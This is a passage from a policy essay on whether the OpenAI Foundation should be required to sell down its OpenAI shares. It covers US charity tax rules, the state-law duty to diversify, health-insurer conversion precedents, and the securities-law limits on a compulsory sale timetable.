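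That reasoning was sound for Congress's purpose, which was to stop rich families from using charities to keep their companies. But a foundation with non-voting shares still gains and loses money with the company. The committee wrote that even in a foundation that had become fairly independent of its donor, "there is a temptation for the foundation's managers to divert their interest" from charity to the success of the business. The senators worried that such managers would neglect their grants; a similar worry at OpenAI is that they would be too lenient with the company.

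### How the limit works

The rule is section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code, which applies mainly to private foundations, the tax class for charities usually funded by one donor, family or company. A private foundation may own up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders own. The insiders, whom the law calls "disqualified persons", include the foundation's managers, its large donors, their close families and companies they control. If a donor's family owns 12% of the votes, the foundation may own 8%. If the insiders own more than 20%, the foundation must generally sell its non-voting shares as well.

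The ceiling rises to 35% if an unrelated outsider has effective control of the company. A 1981 ruling that the IRS, the federal tax agency, cites in its guidance interprets this exception narrowly. In that ruling, a foundation and its insiders owned 35% of a company. The exception applied if one outsider owned the other 65%, but not if several outsiders owned it with no agreement about how to vote, because none of them could control the company alone. A separate safe harbour covers foundations that own no more than 2%.

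A foundation over the limit pays a tax each year of 10% of the value of its excess holdings. If it still has the excess when the taxable period ends, it owes a further 200% of the excess's value. These taxes are too high for any board to accept as a routine expense, so in practice they force a sale.

Foundations that receive shares as a gift or inheritance get five years to sell the excess. The Treasury can allow another five for an unusually large gift of diverse or complicated holdings. To get the extension, the foundation must show that it tried to sell and could have done so only at a price well below fair value. It must also send the Treasury and the state attorney general a plan for the sale.

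Congress was more generous to foundations that already had large holdings in 1969. They had 10, 15 or 20 years to bring their combined holdings with insiders down to 50% of the company, depending on how much they owned together. They then had another 15 years to reach 35%, and to cut the foundation's own votes to 25% if its insiders held more than 2%. A foundation with nearly all of a company's votes could therefore take until 2004 to meet the final limits.

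Many foundations rushed to sell their shares, including Kresge, Dana, Lilly and Robert Wood Johnson, according to Abrahamson. The Amon G. Carter Foundation sold its newspaper and broadcasting businesses for $115 million. Kresge and Ford swapped blocks of shares in their founders' companies, which diversified both portfolios without putting either block on the market. A private commission had warned that the rule would discourage new foundations, because 40% of all past gifts to foundations had been shares that carried control of a company. The number of new foundations lagged in the 1970s but soared from the late 1980s. Rising fortunes and easier estate taxes explain much of that recovery, so the rule may still have put off some donors, though clearly far fewer than the commission feared.

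The sales did not always leave a foundation with a diversified portfolio. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, lists the Lilly Endowment as one of the country's two biggest private foundations. It owns only about a tenth of the drug company Eli Lilly, well within the legal limit, yet those shares make up nearly all of its wealth. Section 4943 limits how much of a company a foundation may own, but doesn't require the foundation to spread its money across companies.

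### The exception for Newman's Own

The actor Paul Newman founded a food company, Newman's Own, and gave its profits to charity. When he died in 2008, a private foundation inherited the whole business. The usual five years to sell, plus the five-year extension, would have run out in 2018, and the foundation would have had to sell most of a company whose appeal to customers was that all its profits went to charity.

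Congress spared the Newman's Own foundation from having to sell in February 2018 by passing an exception that closely fits it without naming it. To qualify, a foundation must own all the company's voting stock and must not have bought its stake. The company must pay all its net operating income to the foundation, after setting aside a reasonable reserve. Large donors and their families may not work for the company or sit on its board, and the company may not have lent them money.

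When Congress finally let a private foundation keep an entire business, one condition was that a majority of the foundation's directors not be directors or officers of the company. The OpenAI Foundation would fail this condition, because in January 2026 all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. It would also fail the profit condition, since outside investors own most of OpenAI.

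### Why the rule does not reach the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, and section 4943 does not apply to most public charities. The exceptions are certain charities that exist to support other charities, and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants. After the restructuring, some commentators speculated that the Foundation had become a private foundation. The law scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity.

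A charity can earn this status by being a church, a school or a hospital, or through public support, as the OpenAI Foundation did. Under the usual test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from government, other publicly supported charities or the general public. Money from any one private donor counts as public support only up to 2% of the total. A charity that gets between 10% and a third of its support from public sources can still pass if other facts, such as regular public fundraising, show that it depends on the public.

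The tax status of the Foundation, a charity with $167 billion, can depend on a single $5 million gift. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows total support of $8.87 million over the five years to 2024, of which $7.69 million, or 86.75%, counted as public. OpenAI deducted nothing for large private donors, so the donors were either small or were public bodies and charities whose gifts count in full. Most of the money, about $5 million, arrived in 2023. If all of that had come from one private donor, only about $177,000 of it would have counted, and public support would have dropped to 32%, just below the one-third threshold. Nothing suggests that OpenAI classified the money wrongly.

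The shares barely affect the calculation, because the test excludes gains from selling capital assets. The Foundation could sell $100 billion of OpenAI stock at a large profit without changing its percentage.

The Foundation's use of the proceeds could greatly change the share of its support that counts as public. Interest and dividends count towards total support but not towards public support. Suppose the Foundation sold $50 billion of shares and bought investments that paid 4% a year in interest and dividends, or $2 billion. It would then need $1 billion a year of public support to keep that share above one-third, or about $220 million to keep it above 10%. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions.

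Diversifying could therefore make the Foundation lose the tax status that exempts it from having to diversify. Because the test covers five years together, the loss would take time, and the Foundation could slow it by choosing investments that pay little income or by giving the money away quickly. It could also raise money from the public, or try to qualify as another kind of public charity. The tax risk isn't a good reason to keep the shares, but anyone who demands a sale should also ask for a tax plan.

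### What would happen if the rule applied

Some critics would welcome a change to private foundation status, since the 5% payout rule would then apply. But section 4943 would be a poor way to insulate OpenAI's foundation from its equity stake.

The IRS measures a foundation's voting stock by multiplying the foundation's share of each class of stock by that class's share of the company's votes. A foundation that owns half of a class with 60% of the votes has 30% of the voting stock. The OpenAI Foundation owns all of the Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint the directors. If votes are measured by the power to elect directors, as they normally are under the tax regulations, the Foundation has 100% of the voting stock and would have to give up most of that power to someone unrelated.

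The Foundation might then be able to keep every ordinary share. Those shares do not elect directors, so the IRS might class them as non-voting stock, which a private foundation can own without limit if its insiders have few votes. A forced sale on those terms would end the Foundation's control but leave its financial exposure, which is the opposite of what the insulation proposals are meant to do.

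The ordinary shares might count as voting stock after all, since their owners can vote to remove directors. The Foundation would then have to sell only a small part of its stake, because dilution has probably brought it down to about 22% already. The 20% it could keep would have been worth $250 billion at OpenAI's November 2026 valuation, and a 5% fall in the share price would have cost the Foundation $12.5 billion.

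The Foundation could also argue that the limit does not apply to OpenAI. Section 4943 does not cover a "functionally related" business, meaning one whose activities themselves serve the charity's purpose. A museum's café is a standard example. The Senate Finance Committee said a scientific charity could also keep whole taxpaying companies that turned its discoveries into human progress, for instance by bringing out innovative products that might not otherwise reach the public. That example strongly supports the Foundation's case. But OpenAI sells subscriptions in competition with Google and Anthropic, and it is hard to argue that the public would otherwise go without chatbots. If the Foundation won this argument, it could keep its entire stake, so the rule would provide no insulation.

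### The state-law duty to diversify

State law comes closer to addressing the financial side of the problem. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA) is a 2006 model law that every state except Pennsylvania has adopted in some form. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where the Foundation is incorporated, both have versions. Both public charities and private foundations must follow it.

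Under the model law, a charity must diversify its investments unless it reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, not diversifying would better serve the fund's purposes. A charity that receives property must also decide within a reasonable time whether to keep or sell it. The duty does not cover "program-related assets", which a charity holds mainly to carry out its charitable purpose rather than as an investment.

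The Class N stock easily fits that exclusion. It pays nothing, and the Foundation holds it to govern the company.

The ordinary shares are a harder case. The Foundation could say that they too serve the mission, because they make it more difficult for other investors to remove the company directors it appoints. But Taylor, OpenAI's chair, defended the stake mainly as a source of money for philanthropy. An asset held to grow in value and pay for grants is an investment, even if the company that issued it has an admirable mission. The Foundation would have a better argument if the shares were its only means of control, as they are for many European foundations that own companies, but the Class N stock gives it control without them.

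How the Foundation describes the stake on its tax returns might help to settle the question. On the 2024 return, OpenAI answered "no" to whether programme-related investments made up at least 5% of the charity's assets. That proves little, because it gave the same answer for ordinary securities and reported total assets of only $14.7 million. The charity evidently carried its claim on the business on its books at little or no value. The 2025 return, the first to include the new shares, should be more informative.

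If the shares are an investment, the Foundation needs special circumstances to keep them all. It could offer several.

The OpenAI Foundation could fairly argue for selling slowly while OpenAI is a private company, because the shares are hard to sell. Before a listing, a large seller must find buyers among a limited number of investors and may need the company's consent. This argument would be much weaker after the stock-market listing that OpenAI plans for 2027, except during the first months, when early shareholders usually agree not to sell.

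The Foundation could also argue that it should keep its shares because their votes protect directors. The model law requires charities to consider whether an asset has a special relationship to their purposes, so this is a reasonable argument for keeping some shares. But cutting the stake from 22% to 5% would weaken the protection only modestly, and that difference doesn't seem to justify keeping nearly all of a charity's wealth in one company.

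The duty to diversify would mean very little if confidence in a company counted as a special circumstance, because every owner of a concentrated fortune can claim such confidence. The reason the directors may find most persuasive for keeping the shares, that OpenAI will probably grow faster than anything else they could buy, has this problem even if it proves correct. According to the comments published with the model law, diversification is the normal requirement, and a decision against it is exceptional and must rest on the charity's needs, not only on what suits a donor. By the same logic, a promise to OpenAI's investors that the Foundation would not sell should carry weight only if the charity itself benefited.

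A founder who sells old shares may owe a huge tax bill, which can be a good reason to keep them. A public charity generally owes no tax on the gain, so it doesn't have this reason to keep its shares.

The Foundation probably has a duty to reduce its holding over time, and a decision never to sell would be difficult to defend. That does not mean a court would order a sale. Courts consider whether directors acted reasonably on what they knew, and rarely replace a careful board's investment decision with their own. A board that commissioned advice, wrote down its reasons and sold a few per cent a year would be fairly safe. Usually, only an attorney general could sue.

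State attorneys general sometimes oppose diversification, as happened in the best-known American fight over a charity's stake in its founding company. In 2002 the trust that supports the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania had more than half its wealth in the Hershey chocolate company, which it controlled. Its trustees looked for a buyer so they could diversify. Local people feared for their jobs, and the state attorney general, who was running for governor, got a court order to block the sale. The trustees abandoned it, and Pennsylvania then passed a law that made such sales harder. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that the cancelled sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, a large part of which would have belonged to the school's trust.

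### The health-insurer conversions

The closest precedent for a sale schedule comes from Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, which began as nonprofit health insurers. In the 1990s, several wanted to become for-profit companies and raise money from investors. They had built their businesses with the tax advantages of nonprofits, so state officials insisted that their value stay with the public.

Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of it to investors in 1993. Blue Cross at first resisted giving up anything close to the full value of the rest. Under pressure from the state, it completed a new deal in 1996 that created two foundations and gave them more than $3 billion, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. One of them, the California HealthCare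 Foundation, received the WellPoint shares and was to sell them gradually, passing 80% of the proceeds to the other, the California Endowment, and keeping 20% for its own work.

The lawyers avoided section 4943 by setting up the California HealthCare Foundation as a social welfare organisation, a tax class the rule doesn't cover. The foundation could profit from its WellPoint shares, but separate agreements prevented it from using them to run the insurer. A voting trust controlled most of its votes, and the trustee generally had to support the directors nominated by WellPoint's own board.

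Missouri did something similar after a long court fight. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri had moved much of its business into a company called RightCHOICE in 1994. Under a settlement that took effect in 2000, the new Missouri Foundation for Health received about 80% of RightCHOICE's shares. The foundation had to put most of them in a voting trust and sell shares in stages, until it owned less than half of the company and later less than a fifth.

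When Empire Blue Cross Blue Shield became a listed company, WellChoice, in 2002, a New York law gave 95% of its value to a public fund that paid for state health spending and only 5% to a new charity. Consumer groups sued, but New York's highest court ruled against them in 2005. The public fund had to use a voting trust and sell its shares in stages.

These deadlines came from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association as well as from charity law. The association, which owns the brand, limited how much of a licensed insurer any single shareholder could control. A converted insurer could have lost the right to call itself Blue Cross if its largest shareholder kept too many votes. The voting trusts and sale schedules satisfied both the association and the states. This made them unusually easy to enforce, because the company would have suffered if the foundation had been slow to sell. No outside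 organization can put a similar condition on OpenAI's use of its name.

Takeovers also left the later deadlines largely untested. WellPoint bought RightCHOICE in January 2002, only 14 months after the Missouri foundation received its shares, for well over $1 billion in cash and WellPoint stock. The foundation exchanged a controlling stake in a regional insurer for cash and a small stake in a much larger company. At the end of 2005, WellPoint bought WellChoice for about $6.5 billion. OpenAI's Foundation can't count on a buyer like that. Hardly any company could pay $1.25 trillion, and a takeover would probably end the control that the Foundation exists to exercise.

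The California Wellness Foundation came from the conversion of the insurer Health Net, as the foundation's chief executive recalls in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. Instead of relying on a voting trust, Health Net gave the foundation shares that had no ordinary votes until the foundation sold them to outsiders for cash.

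### Where the comparison with OpenAI fails

More than 50 organisations used these conversions as a model when they petitioned California's attorney general about OpenAI. They asked him to value the nonprofit's assets, which they put at up to $300 billion, and have OpenAI transfer that value to independent charities. The comparison fit OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to end the nonprofit's control of the business. If the charity was going to stop governing the company, it should at least keep the full value of what it owned and have its own board.

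OpenAI dropped that plan, and the Foundation kept control. In its *November update*, Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, largely because of the Foundation's powers over safety and the company's board, although the group still thought the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. A health foundation has no comparable oversight role. The California HealthCare Foundation could improve medical care in the state without a say in how WellPoint set its premiums, and if it had kept a say, its stake in the company would have given it a reason to prefer higher ones. The states resolved this conflict by ending the foundation's power over the insurer.

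Applying the insurers' whole arrangement to OpenAI would therefore do harm, because a voting trust that had to support the company's own nominees would let the board choose its successors without the Foundation having a say. The useful part is the sale schedule, which the Foundation could adopt without the rest. The insurers' foundations show that a charity can accept a binding schedule for selling a controlling stake in stages and still end up with a large endowment.

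The OpenAI Foundation's stake, at roughly $275 billion, is worth about 90 times what the two California foundations received in 1996. It would also be harder to sell, because the Foundation's safety committee must know about unreleased models and their dangers, and American securities law restricts anyone with such knowledge from selling shares in a listed company. The California foundations largely avoided this problem because they could not influence the insurer and so had little need for its confidential information.

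## How would a compulsory sale timetable work, and what would it cost?

A compulsory sale timetable would set how many OpenAI shares the Foundation must sell and by when. Once OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, the Foundation could probably cut its stake from about 22% of the company to 5% in four or five years without breaking securities law or badly hurting the share price. The Foundation would miss a lot of profit if OpenAI kept growing. The plan is a slow safety measure because the Foundation gains from a high share price until its last sale, especially on days when it sells.

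### Who wants the Foundation to sell

The clearest demand comes from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which has called on the Foundation to diversify in case an AI bubble bursts. The demand, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported it in January 2026, included no percentages or dates.

A share-price crash is a real danger for a charity that depends on one company. The Chronicle noted that some observers compare the OpenAI Foundation with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, and is often called the world's wealthiest nonprofit. Novo Nordisk's shares lost about two-thirds of their value between mid-2024 and late 2025.

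An older argument for selling is that the charity needs cash. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, made it in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, an interview from late 2024, when OpenAI still planned to end its nonprofit's control. He said that owners of shares in an unlisted company often can't sell them, or can sell only a few at a time, until the company goes public. By then, AGI might already be here and the best chance to influence it would have passed. He thought it would be almost negligent for a charity with OpenAI's mission to accept only shares it couldn't sell when AI safety research needed money immediately. Chan Loui, an expert in nonprofit law at UCLA, agreed, and compared the charity's position to waiting for someone to die to collect a bequest. She wanted a mix of cash and shares, and suggested that OpenAI might have to pay out some cash every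 year.

The need for cash justifies only a small sale. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). It has set no time frame for its larger promise of $25 billion. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, $1 billion is less than half a per cent of the stake. Wiblin himself pointed out that fields such as AI governance can't absorb $10 billion all at once. The fear of a crash justifies selling much more, but a charity worried only about a crash could reasonably keep, say, a fifth of its wealth in OpenAI.

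Neither argument is about oversight. To stop the share price from influencing the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the stake has to be small before the committee faces its hardest decisions. Hardly anyone seems to have argued for a sale for this reason. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation came close in the Chronicle's article, where she criticised the Foundation's financial dependence on OpenAI and the two organisations' shared leadership. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could bias safety decisions. That is a reason to change the warrant and, by the same logic, to sell the ordinary shares.

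The Foundation has not announced a sale or a plan for one. A spokesperson said only that the holding would support the mission, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a Chinese news report. In June, Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) described the endowment as a single stake that is hard to sell.

The Foundation had only about $14 million at the start of 2025, according to the New York Times report that Slashdot quoted, yet it has paid out several hundred million dollars in 2026. The money could have come from an unannounced share sale, a loan or a gift from OpenAI. A gift would be the most troubling for oversight, because the charity's grants would then depend on donations from the company it supervises. Regular share sales would give the Foundation an income of its own.

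### Designing the timetable

It would be better to start the timetable when early shareholders become free to sell after OpenAI's stock-market listing, or on a fixed date such as 1 January 2028, whichever comes first. If it could start only after a listing, OpenAI could put it off indefinitely. A safety halt that delayed the listing would also delay the Foundation's chance to diversify, which would perversely penalize caution. The listing date keeps moving. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI wouldn't rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), and by December the expected date was the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

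If OpenAI were still private on the fixed date, the Foundation would have to find buyers itself, and the timetable would need smaller targets. There is some demand for private shares. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital has been selling part of its OpenAI stake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Thrive Capital's first investor letter*). In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees (CTech, *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*). But OpenAI also needs to raise money, often from the same investors, and would not want the Foundation to compete with it for their funds.

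If the Foundation had to sell the $140 billion of shares reported in its 2025 tax filing at an even pace, it would sell $28 billion a year over five years or $14 billion a year over ten. Selling over five years would mean the equivalent of four of OpenAI's August buybacks every year, which is hardly practical before a listing.

A target in dollars is also a poor rule, because the share price moves. At the November valuation, the Foundation could sell $140 billion of its stake and still have about $135 billion in OpenAI, nearly as much as it had at the end of 2025.

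A target for the Foundation's percentage of the company has a different flaw, because the percentage falls without any sale whenever OpenAI issues new shares to other investors. Dilution has probably reduced the Foundation's holding from 26% to 22% since the restructuring, while the value of its stake has doubled. The timetable should therefore specify a number of shares to sell by each date.

The table shows a foundation that starts with 22% of OpenAI and sells the same number of shares each year until it has 5%. It assumes the company stays worth $1.25 trillion and issues no new shares, and it leaves out the warrant. The foundation would sell about $42.5 billion of shares a year.

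| Years since the start | Stake in OpenAI | Value of the stake | Loss from a 5% price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | $275 billion | $13.8 billion |
| 1 | 18.6% | $233 billion | $11.6 billion |
| 2 | 15.2% | $190 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 3 | 11.8% | $148 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 4 | 8.4% | $105 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 5 | 5% | $63 billion | $3.1 billion |

After two years, more than two-thirds of the exposure remains. AI is advancing so quickly that the SSC could easily face some of its most important decisions before then. A timetable that put half of the sales in the first two years would suit the purpose better, but it would require selling slightly more than the 1% of the company per quarter that securities law always allows a controlling shareholder to sell.

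The timetable must allow for pauses when the Foundation is legally unable to sell or the stock exchange has suspended trading, but it shouldn't let directors wait for a better price. Directors who are allowed to wait will usually find a reason to, and the Foundation stays exposed to the share price while they do. Pauses should depend on events outside the directors' control and last no more than, say, 12 months in total. The Foundation would then add the missed sales to later quarters.

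The hardest case for a strict timetable is a crash. If AI shares fell by half, the charity would still have to sell, possibly at the lowest price. That risk seems tolerable, because nobody can identify the bottom of a market at the time, and equal quarterly sales over five years would put only a twentieth of the shares on sale in any one quarter.

By the end of the timetable, the warrant could matter more than the ordinary shares. It would be worth very roughly $55 billion to $80 billion at the November share price, using option-pricing assumptions that fit its year-end value. A 5% fall in the share price would then reduce the warrant's value by $3 billion to $6 billion, compared with $3.1 billion for a 5% stake.

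OpenAI could cancel the warrant, but a charity can't give up something worth tens of billions of dollars for nothing, so OpenAI would have to pay for it. The easiest way would be in ordinary shares, which the Foundation would sell on the same timetable. A cap on the payout would make extreme gambles less attractive, though the Foundation would still gain a lot by getting the share price past the tenfold mark. An investor might buy the warrant if its terms allow a transfer, but probably at a steep discount, since few buyers want an option that could take 15 years to pay anything.

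The Foundation could also assign the warrant to an unrelated charity. The public would keep the value, nobody would have to agree on a price, and the people overseeing OpenAI would no longer profit from a tenfold rise. Assigning the warrant looks like the best choice unless OpenAI offers a fair exchange.

The Foundation would need some of the sale proceeds in cash and bonds to pay for the next few years of grants. It could put the rest in a diversified portfolio that excludes Microsoft and other AI companies. That would leave out several of America's most valuable companies, so the portfolio's returns could differ a lot from the market's. The timetable should forbid the Foundation from lending the proceeds to OpenAI or buying new shares in it. Otherwise OpenAI could ask it to do either the next time the company ran short of cash.

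### What securities law allows

When a company lists, the investment banks that run the offering normally require existing owners to promise not to sell their shares for a set period, usually 180 days. This promise, called a lock-up, is a contract, so the banks can shorten it or let an owner sell some shares in the offering itself. If OpenAI listed in June 2027 with a standard lock-up, the Foundation could start selling in December.

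A compulsory sale timetable would also have to deal with the ban on insider trading, because the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) learns about worrying test results and possible delays long before investors do. An ordinary shareholder with inside information can wait to trade until it is public, but the Foundation might never get that chance, because its committee might always know something important that investors don't.

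A pre-set trading plan under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1 can solve most of this problem. The owner adopts the plan while it has no important undisclosed information, and fixes the amounts, prices and dates of its sales, or a formula for them. The sales can then go ahead even if the owner later learns such information. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, while most other shareholders must wait 30. The Foundation is formally only a shareholder, but because it appoints the whole board, a cautious lawyer would probably tell it to wait 90 days.

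The best time for the Foundation to adopt a plan would be just after the listing, because OpenAI must disclose everything important about the company to investors in its prospectus. The waiting period would then pass during the lock-up. The plan would be easy to write because a compulsory timetable would already set the amounts and dates.

Some executives have abused these plans. Alan Jagolinzer, an accounting researcher, found in 2009 that insiders using them tended to sell before their companies' shares did badly, and were more likely to cancel plans when good news was coming. The Foundation would have much less room for such tactics if it adopted a single plan for all five years and gave up the right to cancel it.

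Under a plan that nobody can cancel, selling $42.5 billion a year would mean selling about $170 million of shares every trading day. The Foundation would have to keep selling even when the SSC had decided to halt OpenAI's main product but hadn't yet announced it. The plan would probably make those sales lawful, but the buyers would still be angry and would want to know why the announcement had taken so long.

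Another SEC rule, Rule 144, limits how quickly the people and organisations that control a company can sell its shares on the open market. In any three months they may sell 1% of the company's shares or the average number that trade in a week, whichever is greater. At 1% a quarter, cutting a stake from 26% to 5% takes 21 quarters, or five years and three months. A foundation that started at 22% in January 2028 would need 17 quarters and would reach 5% in early 2032.

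Most large investors can escape this limit by selling until they no longer have any control over the company. The Foundation can't, because its Class N stock lets it appoint OpenAI's directors however few ordinary shares it has. It can therefore sell those shares without losing that power, but it has to sell them slowly.

The Foundation could sell faster if OpenAI's shares traded heavily. In recent years, about 1.5% of Apple's shares have changed hands in a typical week. If OpenAI's shares traded as actively, the Foundation could sell 1.5% of the company each quarter and cut its stake from 22% to 5% in three years. But a newly listed company often makes only a small part of its shares available to the public at first, so OpenAI might take a while to reach that volume.

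The Foundation could also sell faster through a registered offering, in which OpenAI files a prospectus for the Foundation's shares and banks sell a large block to investors. Rule 144's limit doesn't apply to these offerings. In September 2012 the US Treasury used one to sell $20.7 billion of shares in the insurer AIG that it had acquired when it rescued the company during the financial crisis. But OpenAI would have to disclose any important safety problem in the prospectus, so the Foundation couldn't sell this way while the SSC was secretly considering a halt.

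The Treasury's sale of its Citigroup shares in 2010 is an even closer precedent. The Treasury owned about 27% of the bank after another rescue. Although it had confidential knowledge of the bank, it sold the whole stake between April and December for about $32 billion. It used pre-set trading plans for most of the shares, stopped selling before Citigroup's quarterly results, and finished with a large offering. Citigroup's share price ended close to where it had started. The market for OpenAI's shares might not absorb a stake of that size as easily, because Citigroup's shares were trading in enormous volumes at the time.

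### What selling would cost

Large sales can lower a share price because buyers suspect that the seller knows something bad. Myron Scholes studied large block sales in 1972 and found that the price fall depended more on who was selling than on how many shares they sold. Prices fell most when the sellers were companies and their insiders, who might well have known bad news about the business.

By that logic, a voluntary sale by the OpenAI Foundation could be expensive, because investors would wonder whether the safety committee had seen something alarming. A timetable fixed years in advance would give them much less reason to worry, since the Foundation would have to sell whatever the committee knew. This is one of the better arguments for a compulsory timetable.

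Advance notice doesn't remove the cost entirely. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied nearly 2,000 lock-ups and found in 2001 that share prices fell by about 1.5% around the day the lock-ups expired, although investors had known the date for months. A 1.5% discount on all the shares sold under the five-year timetable would cost the Foundation about $3.2 billion. A 5% fall in the share price today would cost it more than four times as much.

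After a listing, the market could probably absorb the sales. If 0.3% of OpenAI's shares traded each day, which is roughly Apple's rate, daily trading would be $3.75 billion at the November valuation. The Foundation's $170 million in sales would be less than 5% of that. Index funds would also buy some of the shares automatically, because many indexes give a company more weight when more of its shares are available to the public.

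The bigger cost is the growth the Foundation might miss. The next table compares keeping every share with cutting the stake from 22% to 5% in five equal annual steps, assuming that OpenAI's share price rises or falls at a steady rate and that the Foundation earns 7% a year on its other investments. It excludes grants, selling costs and the warrant.

| OpenAI's share price after five years | Foundation keeps every share | Foundation follows the timetable |
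|---|---|---|
| Five times as high | $1,375 billion | $994 billion |
| Unchanged | $275 billion | $307 billion |
| Down 80% | $55 billion | $120 billion |

The timetable costs the charity about $380 billion if OpenAI does extremely well and saves it $65 billion if OpenAI does very badly. Someone who thought both outcomes equally likely, and cared only about expected dollar value, would keep the shares.

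A charity shouldn't value every dollar equally, though. If AI disappointed investors, having $120 billion instead of $55 billion would let the charity pay for more than twice as much work when other donors had probably lost money too. With $1,375 billion instead of $994 billion, it would have more money than anyone has ever managed to give away well, and the Foundation has already found it hard to distribute its first billion.

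The shares may not be such a good investment anyway. Hendrik Bessembinder found in 2018 that most American shares since 1926 had earned their owners less than short-term government debt, and that about 4% of companies accounted for all of the market's gains above the return on that debt. OpenAI may well be among the 4%, but its $1.25 trillion valuation already reflects investors' high hopes that it will be.

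OpenAI's funding round in autumn 2026 is a small test of both sides. In September the company wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reported that sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to the listing, and that the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates were expected to provide much of the money.

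AI shares fell sharply at the end of October, after a week in which investors questioned whether spending on data centres and chips would pay off. The hedge-fund news site HedgeCo.Net reported in *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) that OpenAI cut its funding target to at most $20 billion and that some investors reduced their commitments before the deadline. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that OpenAI had raised $11 billion by early November.

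Even so, people who sold earlier in the year did worse than those who waited. Employees who sold shares to OpenAI in August got a price that valued the company at $852 billion, and by November its valuation was 47% higher. The Foundation would so far have lost out if it had started selling in the summer. But the sell-off showed how quickly demand can shrink. One of the world's most sought-after private companies looked for $30 billion and found $11 billion, while the Foundation would need to find $42.5 billion every year. It would be safer to start selling while there are plenty of buyers.

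Some other foundations have prospered by selling their shares, and others by keeping them. The Ford Foundation sold its last Ford Motor shares in 1974 and has an endowment of around $16 billion. Britain's Wellcome Trust sold its drug company between 1986 and 1995 and now has more than £35 billion. The Lilly Endowment did well by keeping its Eli Lilly shares, largely because the company developed very successful drugs for diabetes and obesity.

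### The pressure while the sales continue

A sale timetable reduces the Foundation's long-run interest in the share price, but until the sales are complete, it gives the Foundation a new interest in the price on particular days. A foundation that never sells can ignore a bad month for the share price, but a bad month would be very expensive for one that had to sell $42.5 billion of shares in one block the next week.

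Research on chief executives suggests that this pressure can change behaviour. Alex Edmans and colleagues studied executives whose shares became available to sell on dates their companies had fixed years earlier. In a 2017 paper, they found that investment grew more slowly when more of a chief executive's shares were about to become available. A 2018 paper by the group found that companies voluntarily released more good news in the months when the shares became available. The Foundation's directors would not personally receive the money from a sale, so the effect on them should be weaker. But they could still be tempted to delay a halt or the announcement of a safety incident until after a sale date.

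Small, frequent sales would remove most of this temptation. Suppose a halt lowers the share price by 5% for one month. If the Foundation sells once a year and the sale falls in that month, it loses about $2.1 billion. If it sells a little every day for five years, it sells about $3.5 billion of shares in that month and loses less than $200 million. A pre-set trading plan can easily spread sales this way, so the timetable should forbid large block sales unless the Foundation is badly behind schedule.

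Spreading out the sales does not protect the Foundation from a permanent fall in the share price. If a halt permanently lowered the price by 5% at the start of the timetable, the Foundation would lose $13.8 billion, the same as without a timetable. Halfway through, it would lose about $8.4 billion.

In theory, the Foundation could avoid the waiting period by agreeing a price with banks up front and delivering the shares over several years. The banks would bear the risk of a fall in the share price. But they would normally protect themselves by borrowing OpenAI shares and selling them immediately, so the market would have to absorb the whole stake at once. No group of banks is likely to agree to such a deal for more than $200 billion of shares. Securities law also restricts hedging by controlling shareholders. The Foundation might manage a deal for a few billion dollars' worth of shares.

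The timetable could pause sales automatically after a safety halt, so that the Foundation wouldn't have to sell while the price was low. The pause would have to begin when OpenAI announced the halt. If sales stopped earlier, investors could work out from the Foundation's public reports of its trades that something was wrong. The pause would also have to last a fixed time, perhaps three months. It would protect the Foundation from a temporary fall in the share price, but leave it exposed to that price for longer.

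Selling also weakens the foundation's financial incentive to prevent disasters. A foundation that expects to own OpenAI shares for decades would lose a lot if a disaster ruined the company in 2034, but one that plans to have sold most of its shares by 2032 would lose much less. This incentive covers only dangers that would also hurt the share price, however. The Foundation's directors would still have a legal duty to protect the public after the last sale, and fulfilling it would then cost the endowment little.

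## Who should manage the shares, and should it be a different charity?

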